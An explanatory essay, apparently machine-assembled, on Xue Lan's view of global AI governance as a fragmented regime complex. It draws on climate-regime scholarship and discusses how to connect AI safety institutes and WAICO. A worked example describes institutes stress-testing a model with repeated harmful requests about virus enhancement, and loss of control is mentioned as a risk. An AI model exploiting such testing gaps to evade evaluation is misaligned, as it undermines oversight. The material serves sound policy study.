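# Xue Lan's "regime complex" account of fragmented global AI governance

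## Xue Lan, his institute and the theory of regime complexes

Xue Lan, a Chinese scholar of public policy, describes the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) as a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Political scientists call such an arrangement a regime complex (机制复合体), and they developed the idea largely by studying environmental problems, especially climate change. Xue applied the term to AI in March 2024 at the China Development Forum, a government conference in Beijing, according to the organisers' summary (China Development Research Foundation, *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会*, 2024).

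Xue took a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University and helped to run Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018. He is now dean of both Schwarzman College and the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) at Tsinghua, and he chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Caixin's *Xue Lan 薛澜* (2024) lists him as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue* adds that he sits on a United Nations (UN) committee of public administration experts and on the forum's leadership panel. He was also one of the 25 signatories of a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks, according to Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management. I-AIIG publishes research and annual reports, holds an international forum on AI cooperation (hosted by the University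 of Melbourne in 2025), runs a research hub with the United Nations University and organises youth competitions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls Xue an important external adviser to the State Council, so he advises one of the main parties to the contest he describes.

### Regimes and regime complexes

In international relations, a regime is a set of shared expectations about how states will behave on some issue. The standard definition is usually credited to the political scientist Stephen Krasner, writing in 1982. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) quotes it as "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge". The four terms run from the general to the specific. In the regime that protects the ozone layer, the principle is that certain industrial chemicals destroy ozone and so harm everyone,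 and the norm is that states should stop making them. The rules are the dated phase-out schedules in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the procedure is the regular meeting at which the member governments tighten those schedules.

For two decades scholars mostly studied regimes one at a time, each with a core treaty and an organisation to run it. In 2004 Raustiala and Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* that international institutions had become too dense for this approach. They studied the control of seeds, plant extracts and plant genes. For most of history people treated these as a common heritage, free for anyone to take. During the twentieth century governments turned them into property. States claimed sovereignty over "raw" resources, such as a wild flower with a useful gene, and granted patents and similar rights over "worked" ones, such as a drug made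 from that flower.

No single negotiation produced the change. Raustiala and Victor trace it through five separate regimes:

- a 1961 convention on the rights of plant breeders
- agreements on crop resources under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization
- a network of crop research centres that keeps large gene banks
- the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on intellectual property
- the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, under which countries that supply genetic material should share in the profits

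They called the whole a regime complex: "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area".

In a regime complex, rules can conflict, and states have no agreed order of precedence for resolving the conflict. This distinguishes it from other arrangements. Under a single treaty, members resolve conflicts through that treaty's own procedures. In a hierarchy, such as a framework convention with protocols beneath it, the higher rule prevails. The rules of unrelated bodies do not conflict because they do not govern the same conduct.

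Raustiala and Victor expected the existing rules in a regime complex to constrain new ones, since negotiators never start from a clean slate. They also expected governments to engage in forum shopping, which means taking a matter to whichever institution is most likely to give the result they want. Inconsistencies would build up where regimes meet, and diplomats would try to contain them with savings clauses, which state that one agreement leaves another undisturbed. Where that failed, they would write rules broad enough to bear several readings and leave officials to find out in practice which reading worked. On Raustiala and Victor's account, this vagueness is closer to a rational response than to sloppy drafting, because reopening one agreement tends to drag in the others, which makes precise rules harder to agree on than vague ones.

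The concept spread quickly. In *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance*, Orsini notes that scholars have since found regime complexes in many subjects, including climate change, forests and fisheries.

### Keohane and Victor on climate change

Later writers rely most on the climate version. Robert Keohane of Princeton University and David Victor of the University of California, San Diego, circulated it as a draft before publishing it in 2011. The draft, *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010), places international arrangements on a continuum. It runs from a fully integrated institution with comprehensive, hierarchical rules to complete fragmentation, which here means that an issue is divided among many bodies with no core and few or no links between them. Regime complexes lie in the middle. Their parts are connected, but no overall design governs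 the connections.

Climate policy fits the description well. Nearly every country joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and its Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets, but only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it. The regime complex also included clubs of large economies such as the G20, bilateral deals on coal and nuclear technology, World Bank funds, a scientific panel, and carbon markets run by American states. Some of the effective parts were not climate institutions. Keohane and Victor cite studies that credit the Montreal Protocol with a larger effect on warming gases than Kyoto, because many of the chemicals that destroy ozone also trap heat.

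Keohane and Victor expect a single regime to form where all the most powerful states want much the same thing across a broad issue. Trade came close for decades, since every member of the postwar tariff agreement gained privately from belonging to it. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Keohane (2010) identified three features of the climate problem that work against a single regime: divergent interests, pervasive uncertainty and the difficulty of making linkages.

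Interests diverge because cutting emissions has immediate costs and uncertain future benefits. At Kyoto, Russia and nearly all developing countries refused limits unless someone paid them. States that share an interest tend to form a club and keep its benefits for members. The George W. Bush administration, for instance, set up a low-carbon technology partnership between the United States and five other Asia-Pacific countries, including China and India, which it intended as an alternative to the Kyoto process.

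Uncertainty matters because governments do not know which measures they or their rivals will manage to carry out. They cannot, then, specify in advance how all the parts of a comprehensive system should fit together.

Linkages are the subtlest of the three because they help explain both fragmentation and cohesion. Trade negotiators can hold a whole bargain together by swapping a concession on steel for one on wheat. Climate negotiators have fewer such swaps available, so a grand bargain is hard to assemble. But states that want deep emissions cuts need some links, because they must compensate reluctant competitors. They tie this compensation to the rules of carbon markets because those markets can raise far more money than foreign aid. These links keep the system from falling apart entirely.

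The draft also lists habit as a factor. The European Union (EU) had built its own climate laws around binding targets and timetables, which would have been difficult to change, so countries with other preferences found it easier to create separate arrangements than to renegotiate existing ones.

Keohane and Victor then argue that a regime complex has two advantages over a single regime. It is flexible across issues, because different groups of states can sign different agreements with rules suited to each. It is also adaptable over time, because governments can change one part without changing the rest, and can try several approaches and keep those that work. They contrast this with Kazakhstan's experience under Kyoto. Kazakhstan spent over a decade asking to join the group of countries with targets so that it could trade in carbon, but the single regime's procedures kept it out.

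This advice depends on what one compares a regime complex with. Keohane and Victor concede that a legitimate, adaptive and effective comprehensive regime would probably be better. They claim only that no such regime was politically available, and that the comprehensive regimes that were available would be weak and hard to reform. Keohane told his London audience that the task was to "make the best of a bad situation". Someone who thinks a strong global treaty is achievable can therefore accept their description of regime complexes and still reject the advice.

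The advantages also do not come automatically. The draft sets out six criteria for a good regime complex, and Keohane and Victor rated the climate arrangements of 1997 to 2008 low on all six.

| Test | What it requires | Weakness in the Kyoto years |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The parts are compatible and reinforce one another | Economic competitors faced different rules |
| Accountability | Others can hold an actor to standards and impose sanctions | Many states had no binding duties to answer for |
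| Effectiveness | The rules suit the problem and states largely comply | No credible means of securing compliance |
| Determinacy | Anyone can readily find out what the rules demand | No compulsory settlement of disputes |
| Sustainability | Only a large shock could overturn the arrangement | The United States was dissatisfied |
| Epistemic quality | The rules match the science and can change with it | The rules were hard to revise and highly political |

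In the final article, published under the same title, Keohane and Victor (2011) replaced effectiveness with fairness as one of the six criteria, which raises the question of how benefits and burdens are divided between rich and poor countries. The article was also more pessimistic. Although Keohane and Victor are the best-known defenders of the climate regime complex, they saw little reason for optimism that the emerging complex would cut emissions fast enough to stop warming at two degrees.

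Later events partly support them. The 2015 Paris Agreement brought nearly every country under one treaty, but each government sets its own target, much like the individual "schedules" of action that the 2010 draft described as a flexible alternative to common targets.

### Carbon credits for HFC-23

One episode from the Kyoto years shows, step by step, how two regimes with good aims can work against each other.

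Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, very roughly three tonnes of it for every hundred tonnes of refrigerant. HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas. Under the Kyoto Protocol's accounting rules, one tonne of it counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Kyoto also created the Clean Development Mechanism, through which companies in rich countries could pay for emission cuts in poorer ones. Each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, or its equivalent in another gas, earned one tradable credit. A factory in China or India that burned one tonne of HFC-23 instead of venting it could therefore earn 11,700 credits. Making a tonne of the refrigerant HCFC-22 produced about 0.03 tonnes of HFC-23, so each tonne of refrigerant could earn about 350 credits (0.03 × 11,700). At an illustrative price of €10 a credit, that was some €3,500 of carbon revenue, which could be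 more than the refrigerant itself was worth. Burning the gas cost well under €1 per credit.

HCFC-22, however, destroys ozone, and the members of the Montreal Protocol had already agreed to phase it out. Under the schedule then in force, developing countries did not have to freeze their output until 2016. In the meantime, factories earned large sums under one treaty for continuing to make a chemical that was due to be phased out under another.

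The two treaties encouraged conflicting behaviour, although they did not contradict each other on paper and no government had broken a rule. This counts as a regime conflict under the political scientist Fariborz Zelli's broad definition, which is an overlap with "a significant contradiction of rules or rule-related behavior".

Neither treaty outranked the other, so the problem was fixed piecemeal. The board of the Clean Development Mechanism limited credits to older factories and capped those credits based on past output. This excluded new plants, but existing ones still had a reason to produce up to the cap. In 2007 the Montreal members brought the developing countries' freeze forward to 2013. The EU, the largest buyer, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits from May 2013. The Montreal members did not make destroying the gas a duty in its own right until 2016, when an amendment agreed at Kigali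 required it as far as practicable.

The case partly supports Keohane and Victor's argument and partly counts against it. They reported estimates that perhaps two-thirds or more of the mechanism's credits did not represent genuine reductions. They blamed the mechanism's monopoly, because bad credits were hard to get rid of when there was only one set of credit rules and many governments could block reform. They wanted buyers to set stricter rules of their own, and the EU's refusal was an example of this. But the perverse incentive arose between two regimes, where nobody was responsible for watching, and that is a cost of having a regime complex.

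### Harmful fragmentation and forum shopping

Other scholars have been warier. In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (2009), Frank Biermann, Philipp Pattberg, Harro van Asselt and Zelli start from the view that nearly every field of world politics is fragmented to some degree, so they distinguish three kinds of fragmentation. It is synergistic when almost all countries belong to a core institution and the other bodies tie their work closely to it. It is cooperative when the links are loose and some important countries stay outside the core, but the main norms do not clash. It is conflictive when the institutions barely connect, rest on opposed principles and draw on rival groups of states. Biermann and colleagues found that cooperative fragmentation may let willing countries agree faster, but with some loss of coverage and fairness. They saw little to recommend conflictive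 fragmentation.

Biermann and colleagues' scheme considers whether the main powers back the same norms. Keohane and Victor's continuum tracks only how tightly institutions connect, so two regime complexes could sit at the same point on it and still differ in whether they have that shared backing. In Biermann and colleagues' view, this difference largely determines whether fragmentation does harm.

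Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs went further in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), a law review article. They argued that fragmentation is partly a strategy of powerful states. These states prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, negotiate at one-off or infrequent meetings, avoid creating strong courts or secretariats, and move to a new venue when the old one becomes too responsive to weaker countries. These practices hurt weaker countries in several ways. A poor country with little leverage on patents might trade its vote on fisheries for help on medicines, but only if both subjects are in the same negotiation. It also has few diplomats to send to a dozen separate forums. Because the resulting disorder looks accidental, no one is held responsible for it.

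Keohane and Victor accepted that forum shopping could in principle set off a race to the bottom, and that a fragmented system can become gridlocked as veto points multiply. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that states unhappy with an institution may set up a rival one to undermine it, and describes this as especially common between strategic adversaries such as the United States and China.

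How much strong states gain is harder to determine, because weak states can shop for forums too. In the plant genetics case, developing countries obtained the biodiversity convention, under which their genetic resources belonged to them and companies should share the profits. Industrialised countries obtained patent rules in the WTO. Each group found a forum that suited it, but the WTO has compulsory dispute settlement backed by trade sanctions, and the convention has nothing comparable.

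## Xue Lan's diagnosis: many AI institutions, none in charge

Xue's use of the term 机制复合体 ("regime complex") for AI rests on a few sentences from the China Development Forum in March 2024, where he listed five challenges for AI governance: law moves more slowly than technology, governments and companies lack information about each other, misuse takes fewer resources than prevention, global governance is hard to organise, and geopolitics interferes. He used the term when discussing the fourth challenge. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary, Xue links global governance with regime complexes and calls AI a typical example, because no country, international organisation or company can solve the problem alone. Many bodies have a stake in AI and want to help govern it. They may not answer to one another, and they may overlap or even contradict one another, which makes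 a global system very difficult to form.

This is close to Raustiala and Victor's definition, but Xue counts companies among the members, while they wrote mainly about agreements between governments. Xue drew no comparison with climate policy.

An English version of the remarks in the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) includes the reasoning but not the term "regime complex". Xue asks whether the UN is "the biggest" of these bodies and answers that it may be unable to manage many businesses. He adds that the Chinese government can regulate Chinese companies but not American ones. The newsletter's account of his keynote of 1 April 2024, which dealt mostly with China's AI industry, does not use the term either. A draft report by I-AIIG and Alibaba, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, opens by describing a similar situation, in which states, international organisations, think tanks and companies all issue their own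 proposals.

Gui Changni, an engineer at the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, reviewed the field in the Journal of Strategy and Decision-Making (2024). Gui lists Xue's five challenges under studies of governance problems and doesn't mention Xue in a separate discussion of regime-complex theory. The link between Xue's diagnosis and climate scholarship therefore comes from the history of the theory and from other writers on AI.

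### The argument of October 2026

Two and a half years later, Xue returned to the subject at much greater length, without using the term. He wrote *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("Global AI governance: current state and opportunities") for the news app of Shandong's provincial broadcaster (Xue 2026). He argues that governments moved in 2026 from forming a consensus to building institutions. In February, 89 countries and two international organisations signed the declaration of India's AI summit, and in July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The contest is now over who defines the rules and how to enforce them.

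Results still fall well short of expectations, and Xue blames four "structural contradictions". The first is fragmentation. His argument about it runs as follows:

1. UN processes, the series of AI summits, regional rules and industry self-regulation overlap.
2. Nobody coordinates them.
3. Each lacks something. The UN has legitimacy but little capacity to carry decisions out, and its strict procedures may be too slow for AI. The summits set agendas but bind nobody. Self-regulation is flexible, but companies do not answer to the public for it.
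4. Adding more bodies has made governance more fragmented and less effective.

Xue concludes that the global system lacks a middle layer with both legitimacy and the power to execute. He considers the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's initiative, an important step towards one. He also writes that no one mechanism could take on the whole of AI governance, so he is not calling for a single world agency.

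The second contradiction is that the major powers disagree and are forming blocs, and the leading technological states treat AI as a race to win. The third is a widening gap in computing power, data, models and talent. This gap leaves countries in the Global South with little voice and with models trained mostly on other people's languages. The fourth is that governance lags behind the risks, because there are no shared technical tools to support safety principles.

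### Overlap, coordination and what each body lacks

AI governance initiatives overlap. Gui counted more than 50 active ones, including a G7 process on advanced AI, a World Health Organization expert group and a forum of companies that build the most capable models.

There is more coordination than Xue suggests. Gui points out that the G7's Hiroshima Process took its core provisions from principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and that a joint EU–US roadmap on trustworthy AI built on the EU's AI Act. Governments borrowed these existing texts without anyone ordering them to. But these links are all among the United States, its allies and Europe, so Xue's premise that coordination is lacking holds better across the political divide than for AI institutions in general.

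The evidence mostly supports Xue on the weaknesses of particular bodies. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but according to Gui, fewer than a quarter had since worked with the agency on tools for putting it into practice. Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership on AI in 2016. Gui writes that several of its members later left because it had achieved too little.

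Xue names regional rules among the overlapping mechanisms but leaves them out when he explains what each kind lacks. They are an awkward case for him because the EU's AI Act has both a legislature behind it and fines for companies that disobey, the combination he finds missing. However, the Act covers only the European market, and the EU can back away from its requirements. Xue notes elsewhere in the article that the EU, under pressure from industrial competition, agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems until the end of 2027.

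So institutions can combine legitimacy with execution where states have already pooled some sovereignty, but few states want to do that for AI worldwide. Gui finds governments wary of creating a specialised AI organisation and more comfortable adding AI to the agendas of bodies they know, such as the G7 and G20. Xue's remark about American companies points to the same obstacle. The governments of the places where a company operates have the power to make it comply, and a global middle layer would have only as much of that power as they delegated to it.

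### Whether more institutions make governance worse

The claim that adding bodies has reduced effectiveness is the hardest of the four to defend. Xue offers no measure of effectiveness and no comparison with when there were fewer bodies. The weaknesses he lists also don't depend on the number of bodies, since a non-binding summit would be no more binding if it were the only forum.

Keohane and Victor's argument that loose arrangements are flexible and easier to revise also counts against Xue. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick applied it to AI in a Carnegie Endowment paper published three days before Xue spoke at the forum. They expect a regime complex with four jobs: building a shared scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, spreading the benefits, and protecting collective security. Sharing AI's benefits with poor countries calls for something like the UN, while other tasks may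 be possible only among a few states with the relevant technology or similar values. Because treaties take years to negotiate, Klein and Patrick would start with non-binding declarations and let existing organisations absorb them gradually.

They still accept much of Xue's complaint. They warn that with no institution in charge, institutions can duplicate one another's work and leave gaps, and governments become harder to hold to account. They propose that governments agree on shared principles early. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *International Affairs*. They call the existing regime complex for AI weak and consider strengthening it the most desirable and realistic course.

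Gui sees the regime complex as something to build, whereas Xue's 2024 remarks present it as an obstacle to a global system. In Gui's proposal, companies would handle most of the technical layer, companies and neutral professional bodies would handle the ethical layer, and states and international organisations would handle the law. The UN would act as an "umbrella" with two new centres, one to share the latest science and the other to collect reports on national rules and on advanced civilian research. This role for the UN draws on the view, now held by some scholars, that regime complexes contain an informal hierarchy of core and peripheral bodies. That view departs from the original definition, in which no institution ranks above another. The proposal also assumes that the major powers would accept the UN as the core, which is much of what is in dispute.

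Xue's best evidence that fragmentation does harm comes from safety testing. Several governments have set up institutes to examine advanced models, but Xue writes that these institutes are divided along political lines. He says the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is not inclusive and India is preparing a separate network for the Global South. Countries also use their own risk frameworks, safety baselines and test procedures and don't formally recognise one another's results, so they cannot check their conclusions about the same model against each other. Technology controls and limits on exchanges have also disrupted joint research. Xue calls the resulting shortage of shared tools a matter of survival, now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find software vulnerabilities on a large scale by themselves.

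Suppose one institute tests a model with its safeguards on and finds that it refuses to help with a cyberattack, while another tests it with the safeguards off and finds that it is very capable of helping. Both findings are correct, but a third government that sees only the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe" learns almost nothing from them. This problem arises because the institutes aren't connected. Two institutes could even be better than one, since different methods catch different faults, provided each can interpret the other's results. Xue cites no actual case of a model passing in one country and failing in another, so the size of the problem is uncertain. But the mechanism is plausible, and more specific than his general claim about the number of institutions.

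### Rivalry between the major powers

The division of the safety institutes into camps suggests that hostility between governments, more than overlap between institutions, may explain the failures Xue describes. If overlap were the main problem, friendly governments would have about as much trouble with it as hostile ones, but the OECD and the G7 managed to share a text, while the Chinese and American sides struggle to connect even a handful of testing bodies.

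Klein and Patrick treat cyberspace as a warning. Discord among the major powers produced extreme fragmentation there, and governments fought over who should lead the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. On this reading, rivalry leads to separate institutions because each side builds or favours the forum it can influence. Roberts and colleagues also list AI's central place in competition between states among the main barriers to cooperation, along with dysfunctional international institutions and disagreement over priorities.

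Xue calls his four contradictions intertwined and does not rank them. In 2024 he treated geopolitics separately from the regime complex. When he discusses rivalry, he puts most of the blame on the United States, though he does not name it in the key passage. In his view, the leading technological states deregulate and invest at home, use export controls and capital restrictions abroad, and sell "full-stack" packages of AI technology to lock other countries into their systems. He thinks they use talk of governance and national security to disguise a technological blockade.

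The American government describes the same policies as defensive. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) presents export controls as a way to keep advanced computing from adversaries, and full-stack exports as a way to keep allies from depending on those adversaries' technology. It also says that international bodies have promoted burdensome rules and yielded to Chinese influence over standards. Each government thus sees the other's exports as a bid for control, and neither has much reason to trust a forum where the other is influential.

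Xue's account is one-sided here, because the article presents China only as a source of solutions. His colleague Xiao Qian, vice dean of I-AIIG, spreads the responsibility more widely. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026) names data localisation rules as a barrier, alongside controls on advanced chips. China is among the countries with such rules, which require companies to keep data inside the country.

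Xiao also sees the fragmentation in differing national laws, rather than in the overlapping international bodies that Xue describes. Xiao's concern is that companies then face conflicting standards, repeated compliance work and uncertainty. This problem would remain even if the world had only one international AI organisation, as long as every country kept what Xiao calls "an entirely separate rulebook".

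Recent diplomacy gives some support to the view that rivalry matters more than overlap. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, noted that the United States and China were reportedly planning their first dedicated AI safety talks since President Trump's return to office. In September 2026 the American government announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments did this without merging or closing any institutions.

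Rivalry explains the split in safety testing, the failure that worries Xue most, better than the number of institutions does. It does not explain why so many states that adopted UNESCO's recommendation did little with it, and the UN's slow procedures would be a problem even if states got along better.

### Whether one central body would do better

Klein and Patrick found that the search for a single strong AI institution, an obvious alternative to many uncoordinated ones, had faded in less than a year because the problems were too varied, the actors too different and the geopolitics too difficult. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", a reference to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon backed the idea.

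The nuclear model fits AI poorly in one respect relevant to Xue's argument. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers open to inspectors only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency built the same way would bind states that trail in AI but largely exempt the leading ones, whose laboratories build the most dangerous models.

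In *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed whether AI governance should be centralised. Gui lists their six considerations: political power, efficiency and participation, the slowness and brittleness of central institutions, breadth versus depth, forum shopping, and policy coordination. Power and efficiency favour a central body, which can stand up to powerful actors and is cheaper for small states to take part in. Slowness and brittleness count against it, since a badly designed central body is hard to replace and leaves no alternative when it fails.

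The choice between breadth and depth matters most for Xue's account. An institution can usually either attract many members by asking little of them or impose strict rules on a few. Xue describes this as an unresolved conflict between broad inclusion and effective rules. Centralising would not remove it, because the same reluctant states would sit in the new body. Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought that separate institutions might organise themselves over time and that a fragmented system need not lead to harmful forum shopping. The borrowing between the OECD and the G7 is a small example of such self-organisation, but the safety institutes have not organised themselves this way so far.

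### How far the climate comparison holds

Klein and Patrick cite climate change as an earlier example of a regime complex. Keohane's reasons for expecting such an arrangement apply at least partly to AI, where interests also diverge and uncertainty is, if anything, greater. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes immense uncertainty about future risks even among AI developers. In 2024, Xue spoke of "mutual ignorance" between companies, which do not know what worries regulators, and regulators, who do not know what the technology may do.

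Gui cites estimates that AI reached large-scale use in one year, compared with seven for the internet and twenty for electricity. This speed strengthens the case for a regime complex, because rules that officials can change piece by piece suit a fast technology better than a treaty that takes a decade to amend. But the trial and error that Keohane and Victor counted on takes time, and governments may still be assessing the rules for one generation of models when the next arrives.

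AI development is also more concentrated than greenhouse gas emissions. China and the United States are the two largest emitters, but nearly every factory, farm and car in the world contributes. In AI, Xue considers China and the United States the only two countries able to build every part of the technology themselves. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover most of the dangerous work, which makes the missing middle layer look less urgent for the gravest risks. But companies hold much of the expertise and information. A government can estimate national emissions from fuel statistics, but it largely depends on the company that built an unreleased model to learn what that model can do.

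A sharper difference is that AI has military value. A country that cuts its emissions may lose some industry to a rival, but a country that slows its AI research may also give the rival a military advantage. Climate negotiators worry about free riders, who benefit from other countries' cuts, whereas AI negotiators must also worry that restraint will leave their countries vulnerable. Agreement therefore depends on verification, which has to cover laboratories that states and companies want to keep secret. Gui notes that talks on military AI have stalled and suggests starting with modest confidence-building measures.

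Finally, climate policy has a common unit. Measuring every greenhouse gas in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent lets governments compare national efforts, set targets and trade credits between separately designed systems. The HFC-23 affair showed how badly the conversion can go wrong, but people could spot the mistake because they could check the arithmetic. AI policy has no common unit for comparing a biased hiring system, a model that helps design a pathogen and the loss of control over an advanced system.

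Institutions that govern AI therefore cannot link through a price or a shared target, as carbon markets can. The nearest substitute is for one institution to accept another's test results. The lack of mutual recognition is thus a more serious defect in AI governance than a similar gap would be in climate policy, and Xue's complaint about testing carries more weight than his complaint about the number of institutions.

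## Xue Lan's remedy: a division of labour and rules that connect institutions

Xue's October 2026 article proposes layered governance rather than a single world agency, with each institution doing the work it is best suited to. The UN, which has the widest membership and the most legitimacy, would be the "main channel" and concentrate on core functions such as capacity building, or helping poorer countries acquire the skills and tools to use AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and national research institutes would be mainly responsible for technical standards and the mutual recognition of safety evaluations, under which countries accept one another's tests of AI models. Major powers would handle the most sensitive issues in bilateral talks or small groups.

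"Main channel" is an official Chinese phrase. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), in *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程*, a journal article from Fudan University in Shanghai, take it to mean that the UN connects other mechanisms and aligns their norms, without exclusive authority over them. Xue gives the UN a narrower job, since testing and hard bargaining would happen elsewhere. Some of the evidence in Jiang and Jiang's article supports this narrower role. The UN's own AI work is fragmented, and they cite a UN count of 729 AI projects across 53 UN bodies, with no dedicated department to coordinate them. Most of the UN's instruments on AI are voluntary, and its search for consensus tends to keep military uses off the agenda.

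### Interface rules

Xue writes that layering depends on interface rules (接口规则), which settle how one institution recognises and uses another's results. He asks how a UN process would recognise an ISO testing standard, and how an agreement between major powers would become a multilateral rule. He warns that without such rules, layering would only make fragmentation worse.

He doesn't explain why, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Limiting the danger from a model that can help build weapons would involve all three layers. A technical body would measure the danger, the major powers would agree on a limit, and the UN would bring in other countries. If the powers choose a limit that the technical body cannot measure, or the UN trains officials to use tests that nobody else accepts, the effort can fail even though each institution does its own job well. The trouble with HFC-23 similarly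 arose between two treaties.

An interface rule gives one institution's decision an effect inside another. It differs from the savings clauses that Raustiala and Victor described, which keep two agreements from interfering with each other.

Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest a related idea called "interface-type cooperation" (接口型合作) in *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a Fudan report published three months before Xue's article. Their interfaces would mostly connect technologies rather than institutions, which are Xue's focus. They want rival countries to agree on shared data formats, evaluation tools and connections between models, so that their technologies remain minimally compatible even if wider cooperation fails. They also cite a forecast by the market research firm IDC that differences in national law will force about 70% of multinational companies to run separate AI systems in different jurisdictions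 by 2028.

### An illustration: one model, two verdicts

Suppose institutes in countries A and B test the same frontier model to see whether it will help a user make a virus more dangerous.

Institute A sends the model 400 harmful requests, once each, and gets four harmful answers, a rate of 1%. The institute's limit is 5%, so it calls the model safe.

Institute B reasons that a determined attacker would keep trying, so it makes 50 attempts at each of 100 requests and counts a request as a failure if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Institute B therefore finds about 40 failures in 100 requests, far above its 10% limit, and calls the model unsafe.

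The model behaved the same way both times. An interface rule would have to settle at least four matters before a UN process could recognise the two results.

| Matter to settle | A possible rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Test method | Both institutes test the same version with the same safeguards, and report failures after one attempt and after 50 | The figures become comparable |
| Evidence shared | Institutes exchange scores, settings and logs, and give one another a confidential sample of the requests | Others can repeat the test without publishing dangerous material |
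| Who accepts the result | The UN's scientific panel on AI uses reports from any institute that independent assessors have approved | Governments cannot dismiss a result merely because a rival produced it |
| What follows from a failure | The home government warns other governments and has the developer fix and retest the model by a set date | The result leads to action |

Under this rule both institutes would report roughly 1% and 40%, and they would instead disagree about how persistent an attacker a safe model should withstand. That can't be settled by a testing standard, because it depends on how much risk governments will accept. The last row is also the hardest to agree on. Governments could share methods and evidence for years without promising to act on a bad result.

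### The earlier idea: a safety bottom line

Xue had suggested a simpler division of labour in March 2024. According to *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, he told the magazine China Newsweek that countries had "obvious common interests" in preventing a loss of control over AI. These interests could support global rules, like those for civil aviation safety, that set safety bottom lines no country's AI may cross. National governments could deal with the ordinary risks of using AI in society.

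Aviation already combines a bottom line with an interface rule. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must accept another's airworthiness certificate if it was issued under requirements that meet the international minimum. Countries may set stricter rules for their own aircraft. The system still relies on trust between regulators. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, China's regulator grounded the aircraft two days before the American regulator that had certified it did.

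The comparison with aviation is weaker in other respects. Common certificates help aircraft makers sell abroad and airlines land there, whereas AI developers can offer their models in many countries without any such certificate. Investigators can usually establish why an aircraft crashed, while experts still disagree about how to measure the gravest risks from AI. And once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it the way regulators can ground an aircraft.

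The 2026 article keeps the bottom line and adds institutions to support it. Xue starts from the principle that AI must always remain under human control. He asks governments to work together to prevent the use of AI to design chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to protect critical infrastructure from AI attacks, and to prevent loss of control. He thinks international consensus is firmest on these subjects and that WAICO's first special working groups should therefore cover them.

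### WAICO's first two tasks

Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Serbia, signed the WAICO treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). That made the 37 members Xue counts in October. By November there were 38 (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

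Xue suggests that WAICO begin with two tasks. The first is a technical framework for the mutual recognition of safety evaluations, the area where he sees the most international agreement and manageable political sensitivity. The second is large-scale training in the use of open models, whose weights anyone can download and adapt. Chinese open models lead in downloads worldwide, and training would produce measurable results. He expects such useful, professional work to build WAICO's credibility gradually and attract more members.

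China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that, at the conference that launched WAICO, President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. That is about 1,000 a year, so Xue's programme would have to be much larger to make a difference across dozens of countries.

Both tasks overlap with work Xue gives to other institutions. He assigns mutual recognition to ISO and research institutes, and capacity building to the UN. His description of the layers does not mention WAICO. Perhaps he intends WAICO to carry out what the UN and ISO agree, which would make it the middle layer he finds missing. But the article doesn't explain how WAICO would share the work with them, which is the kind of question interface rules are meant to answer.

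### Whether WAICO fills the gap or adds another body

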